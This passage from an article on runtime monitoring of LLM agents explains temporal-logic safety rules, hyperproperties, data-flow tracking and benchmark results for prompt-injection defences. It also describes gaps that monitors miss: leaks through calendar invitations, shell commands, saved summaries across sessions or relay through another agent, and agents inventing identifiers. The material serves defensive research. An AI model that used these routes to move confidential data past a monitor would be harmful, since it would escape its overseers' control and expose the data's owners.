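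A related test compares a new formula with rules already in force. In *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, Li, Tian and Zhong (2025) have a model write a formula for a driving task, then check whether every run that satisfies it also satisfies the fixed safety rules. If not, the software produces a counterexample, which a model uses to revise the formula. For an agent under the file rule, the task "read the file, then email a summary", F(e ∧ F b), would fail this check with the counterexample "e b". Li and colleagues report that none of the final formulas violated the safety rules.

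That result is only as good as the safety rules, which the method takes as given. The rule in the paper's running example appears to be wrong. It expresses a right turn, then 500 metres straight on, then a left turn as right_turn → straight_500m → left_turn. The arrow means "if ... then" within a single step, so the formula does not specify an order. The mistake seems related to the students' misreading of the second half of a conditional as "and then". Checking the formula against a run with the three manoeuvres in the wrong order would have revealed it.

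Finally, someone has to confirm on the real system that the trigger can occur. The tester plants a harmless file marked as confidential, has the agent read it, and then has it try to send a message. The monitor should set e at the read and refuse the message. This test catches the misspelt tool name and also a monitor that nobody switched on. It covers only the routes the tester thought of, so a test with read_file doesn't cover a shell command that prints the same file. The test has to be repeated whenever the tools change, because renaming a tool can make the rule vacuous.

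## What can still go wrong when the formula is satisfied?

A monitor's only input is log entries, such as tool names, arguments and results. *Grounding* is the step of determining from these entries whether e and b are true. Suppose the test for b checks only for use of the email tool, and the agent copies text from the confidential file into a calendar invitation for an outside guest. The monitor leaves b false, so G(e → G ¬b) is satisfied even though the agent sent out confidential text.

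Errors about e do more damage than errors about b. If the test for b misses a message, only that message gets through, but if the test for e misses the read, the ban never starts and every later message gets through. False alarms about e are also worse, because mistaking a harmless document for a confidential one blocks all messages for the rest of the session. If a classifier makes this mistake on 1% of harmless documents, independently each time, an agent that opens 100 of them has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of being blocked from sending email.

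Grounding a proposition is easy when it only concerns which tool the agent called and whether the call succeeded. That is why, on SOPBench, better information would have raised the share of unsafe sessions caught by Xiao and colleagues' rules by only 0.3 percentage points. Propositions about meaning are harder to ground. On R-Judge, a set of 571 recorded sessions labelled safe or unsafe, ContrAgent's rules caught 87% of the unsafe sessions, and 97% of their alarms were correct. The sessions they missed were harmful because of what the text meant, which a fixed test on tool calls could not detect.

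Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded sessions from 22 models on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against hidden instructions. Their rules block an action with side effects if its target, such as a recipient, came from a tool's output and is not one of the task's legitimate targets. The rules cut the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. No component tried to detect the attacker's text.

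This result probably overstates how well the rules work, because their legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which an operator would not normally have. A replay also cannot show what the agent would have tried after a block, so it counts every blocked attack as stopped. A version with rules learned from the attacks themselves had an attack success rate of 1.7%, but it was tested on those same attacks. With GPT-4o, the rules reduced successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed one fewer ordinary task. A rival defence that uses a language model to remove tools in advance let 6.84% of attacks succeed, with the same share of ordinary tasks completed, but it adds about 500 milliseconds per call, compared with 0.16 for ContrAgent.

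Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. For example, the harm was in the agent's own reply, or the attack only diverted the agent from its task. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call whose arguments were all legitimate. A better formula over the same propositions would not catch these attacks, because the propositions have the same values as in a harmless session.

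### Safe plans and unsafe executions

Robots make grounding harder, because whether a phone is too close to water depends on physical detail. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, evaluated language models that control simulated household robots. They checked safety at three levels:

- **Meaning.** The model translates safety rules from English into LTL, and software checks whether each formula is logically equivalent to a reference formula.
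- **Plan.** The model writes a high-level plan, and software checks it against LTL rules before the robot moves.
- **Trajectory.** The robot attempts the task several times in a simulator. Software merges these runs into a tree and checks CTL formulas on it.

The rules either forbid a state, such as liquid near electronics, or require an order of events, such as turning the stove off after turning it on. The table shows results from the paper's revised version.

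| Model | Rules translated correctly | Safe plans | Safe executions | Safe and successful executions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 89.9% | 67.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 91.9% | 55.0% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 26.9% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 96.5% | 34.9% | 15.0% |

Executions were much less safe than plans, but the two columns come from different simulators and tasks, so the gap does not measure how often a safe plan is executed unsafely. The second simulator models more physical detail, and the separate controller that turns the model's commands into movements can add hazards. The results also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In the paper's first version, which used tasks centred on hazards, only 5.7% of Claude Sonnet 4's executions were safe.

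A safe plan seems to be weak evidence of a safe execution. Claude Sonnet 4 translated more rules correctly than GPT-5.5 and wrote slightly safer plans, but its executions were safe less than half as often as GPT-5.5's. If the rules mention only the plan's steps, a plan to put a phone down in the kitchen can satisfy all of them, and the robot may still leave the phone in the sink.

Zhan and colleagues state that their method gives no formal guarantee, because the tree contains only sampled runs. It lacks paths that the robot could take, so AG φ can be true of the tree even if the robot can violate φ. If one run in ten breaks a rule, five sampled runs will include no violation 59% of the time. The six-state graph discussed earlier had the opposite problem, because it contained paths that the agent never takes.

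### Does the message depend on the secret?

An organisation that adopts the file rule probably wants outsiders to learn nothing from the file. If grounding is perfect and the file can influence the agent only after a read, the rule achieves this. It allows messages only before the first read, so their contents cannot depend on the file. But the rule also blocks harmless messages, so an organisation might prefer the weaker rule "after reading the file, the agent sends nothing that depends on its contents".

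No LTL formula can express the weaker rule, because the rule is not a property of single runs. Suppose the file records whether the company will drop a supplier. The agent reads it and then emails the supplier to book a delivery.

| Run | The file's answer | Delivery day in the email |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | Thursday |
| 2 | no | Thursday |
| 3 | yes | Friday |
| 4 | no | Friday |

An agent whose possible runs are 1 and 2 always books Thursday, and one whose possible runs are 3 and 4 always books Friday, so neither agent's email reveals anything. But an agent whose possible runs are 1 and 4 reveals the answer through its choice of day.

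No set P of runs exists such that an agent complies with the rule exactly when all its runs are in P. If one did, it would contain runs 1 and 2 because the first agent complies, and runs 3 and 4 because the second does. It would then contain all the runs of the third agent, so that agent would count as compliant even though it leaks the answer.

The rule has to compare runs. If two runs differ only in the secret, the agent must send the same messages in both. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines such requirements in general. A property is a set of runs, and a *hyperproperty* is a set of properties. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all its runs is a member. In the example, {1, 2} and {3, 4} are members and {1, 4} is not. Clarkson and Schneider extended safety and liveness to hyperproperties and proved that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety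 hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty, as Alpern and Schneider had shown for properties.

The logic HyperLTL adds quantifiers over runs to LTL. In it, one can write the requirement as:

∀π ∀π′ (same-out W ¬same-in)

Here π and π′ are runs. At each step, same-out means that the agent sends the same thing outside in both runs, and same-in means that it receives the same input in both, apart from the file's contents. A reply to a message counts as input at the next step. W ends the comparison once inputs other than the file's contents differ, because the agent may then write different messages for harmless reasons.

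Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even when the file is the same. For such an agent, the requirement should compare how likely each message is. An agent that picks Thursday or Friday by a coin toss, whatever the file contains, has all four runs and reveals nothing. If a monitor then blocks runs 2 and 3, only 1 and 4 remain, and the day reveals the answer. Blocking runs can therefore create a leak, although it can never make a system violate an LTL rule that it satisfied before.

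*Self-composition* turns some hyperproperties into ordinary properties. It runs two copies of a system with different secrets and checks that the copies never send different messages. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* describes how to extend the method to more hyperproperties and check them with tools that engineers already use on industrial designs. For a language model, testers can at least run the same session repeatedly with two versions of the file. A consistent difference in the messages shows that they depend on the file, but finding no difference in the tested sessions does not rule this out.

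*Data-flow tracking* is an approximation that works on a single run, so a live monitor can use it. The software labels data from the file as secret, passes the label on to anything derived from that data, and blocks messages that carry the label. Xiao and colleagues name CaMeL, Fides and RTBAS among the systems that track information this way. Unlike the file rule, tracking can allow messages after a read if they don't derive from the file.

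As with FORGE, a cautious tracker treats everything a single agent writes after the read as derived from the file, which has the same effect as the file rule. To improve on that rule with a cautious tracker, engineers have to keep the file out of the transcript of the model that writes the messages, for example by giving it to a separate model, which limits what the agent can do with the file. A less cautious tracker looks for copied values, as ContrAgent does on AgentDojo. This takes a fraction of a millisecond but misses information that the model has rewritten. Labels on text can also miss information revealed by the agent's choices. If the agent emails the supplier only when the file contains "yes", the email may include nothing from the file, but its arrival still reveals the answer.

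### Whose history counts?

O e reaches back only to the start of the log, and in ContrAgent's model each session starts with an empty history. Suppose that on Monday the agent reads the file and saves a summary, and on Tuesday it opens the summary in a new session and emails it. If c again stands for any other step, Monday's run is "e c" and Tuesday's is "c b". Each run satisfies the file rule, but the joined run "e c c b" violates it.

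An empty history is appropriate if nothing carries over from Monday, since the agent then knows nothing about the file on Tuesday. But if it keeps notes, memories or files, the record has to last as long as they do. One remedy is to evaluate the rule on a shared log of all sessions. A cheaper one is to pass on the history bit. Let h be true at the start of a session if the agent read the file in any earlier session. The rule becomes:

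(h → G ¬b) ∧ G(e → G ¬b)

This gives each new message the same verdict as the joined log would, because the only fact the rule uses from earlier sessions is whether a read occurred. In ContrAgent, an operator could store h as a context value, which can be present before the first action.

The drawback is that h never becomes false again, so an agent that has read the file once can never send another message unless a human lifts the ban. It may be more practical to track data flow at the level of whole files, marking the summary itself as confidential so that opening it makes e true. Sessions that never open the summary can then send messages freely.

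The rule lapses in the same way when one agent reads and another sends. If agent A reads the file and saves a summary in a shared folder, and agent B emails it, each agent's own log satisfies the rule. A shared log exposes the violation, but as the comparison with FORGE showed, the plain rule on a shared log also blocks agents that have had no contact. ContrAgent's proposition Flow(A, B), "B reads data that A wrote", allows a narrower rule:

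G(e_A → G(Flow(A, B) → G ¬b_B))

The formula requires that, after A reads the file, B stop sending once it reads anything A wrote. This is slightly too strict, because it applies even to data A wrote before reading the file. The formula also misses a summary that reaches B through a third agent. To cover such chains, the software can keep one history bit for each agent and pass it on at every contact, much as FORGE's recursive rule does.

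Most systems do not address multi-agent safety. Dantas and colleagues compared seven verification and enforcement systems, not including FORGE, and found only one that addressed it even in part. Xiao and colleagues leave contracts that span several agents to future work.

### The verifier tax

An agent with a monitor may also complete almost no tasks safely. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports that a verifier blocked up to 94% of non-compliant actions on τ-bench, the benchmark on which Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C. But in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and successfully.

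The study covered 2,970 sessions with two small open-weight models. In the guarded version, the same model plans, acts and checks each action against the policy. If it rejects an action, it explains why and tries again, up to three times per turn. After that, the software accepts the last proposal. A separate script then audits the log. Each cell in the table gives the share of all tasks that succeeded, then the share that were also safe.

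| Model and domain | No verifier | Verifier with policy rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

The verifier did not reduce safe success, which was already close to zero without it. It clearly increased computation, with roughly twice as many model calls and 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Rejections did little to reduce success. Sessions with a rejection but no other error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for sessions with no errors or rejections.

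The 94% comes from GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, where a fifth of all tasks still ended in an unsafe success. Forced acceptance occurred in only 28 of the 1,980 sessions with a verifier, so most of the unsafe actions must have passed the check. The most common violation in the audit was inventing identifiers, such as a customer ID. Sah and colleagues note that a verifier which only reads text struggles to recognise these, and propose a program that checks whether each identifier appeared earlier in the session. The result is therefore largely a grounding failure. Agents without a verifier also invented identifiers, which counts against Dantas and colleagues' suggestion that agents look for other unsafe routes after a block.

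Agent-C, by contrast, raised the share of tasks completed within policy on the same benchmark, and ContrAgent barely lowered success on SOPBench. Several differences could explain this:

- **Models.** Both of Sah and colleagues' models were weak, but this cannot be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-8B, which is smaller than either, completed far more retail tasks with Agent-C.
- **Checkers.** A small language model judged each action, whereas Agent-C and ContrAgent apply formal rules exactly.
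- **Rules.** The audit counted any invented identifier as a violation. Agent-C's conformance score covers only the rules it enforces, and an invented gift card could pass one of them.
- **Tasks.** SOPBench scores permitted and forbidden tasks separately, so ContrAgent's 90% is not a joint score for safety and success.

The rules are probably the most important difference, because the audit alone takes GPT-OSS-20B from over 20% success to almost no safe success. The simulated customer may also matter. In a separate series of retail tests with the same 15-turn limit, GPT-OSS-20B completed only 3.2% of tasks. Sah and colleagues warn against comparing the two series because the customer, played by another language model, behaves randomly. But such a large difference makes all the success rates less reliable. Settling the question would require testing both kinds of checker with the same models,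 tasks and audit.

In their August 2026 survey, Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for the verifier tax "Very Low", the lowest grade on the GRADE scale for certainty of evidence, which means the true figures are likely to differ substantially from the reported ones. They started from "High" and took off one level for each of three reasons: the study tested a single configuration and gave no confidence intervals for the main figures, it covered only transactional tasks, and nobody has replicated it. They word the claim as "Enforcement reduces SSR", where SSR is the safe success rate, but Sah and colleagues' results do not show such a reduction.

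The survey graded seven of its nine graded claims "Very Low". One of the seven is the optimistic claim, based on the studies of Agent-C and AgentSpec, that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance in closed domains.
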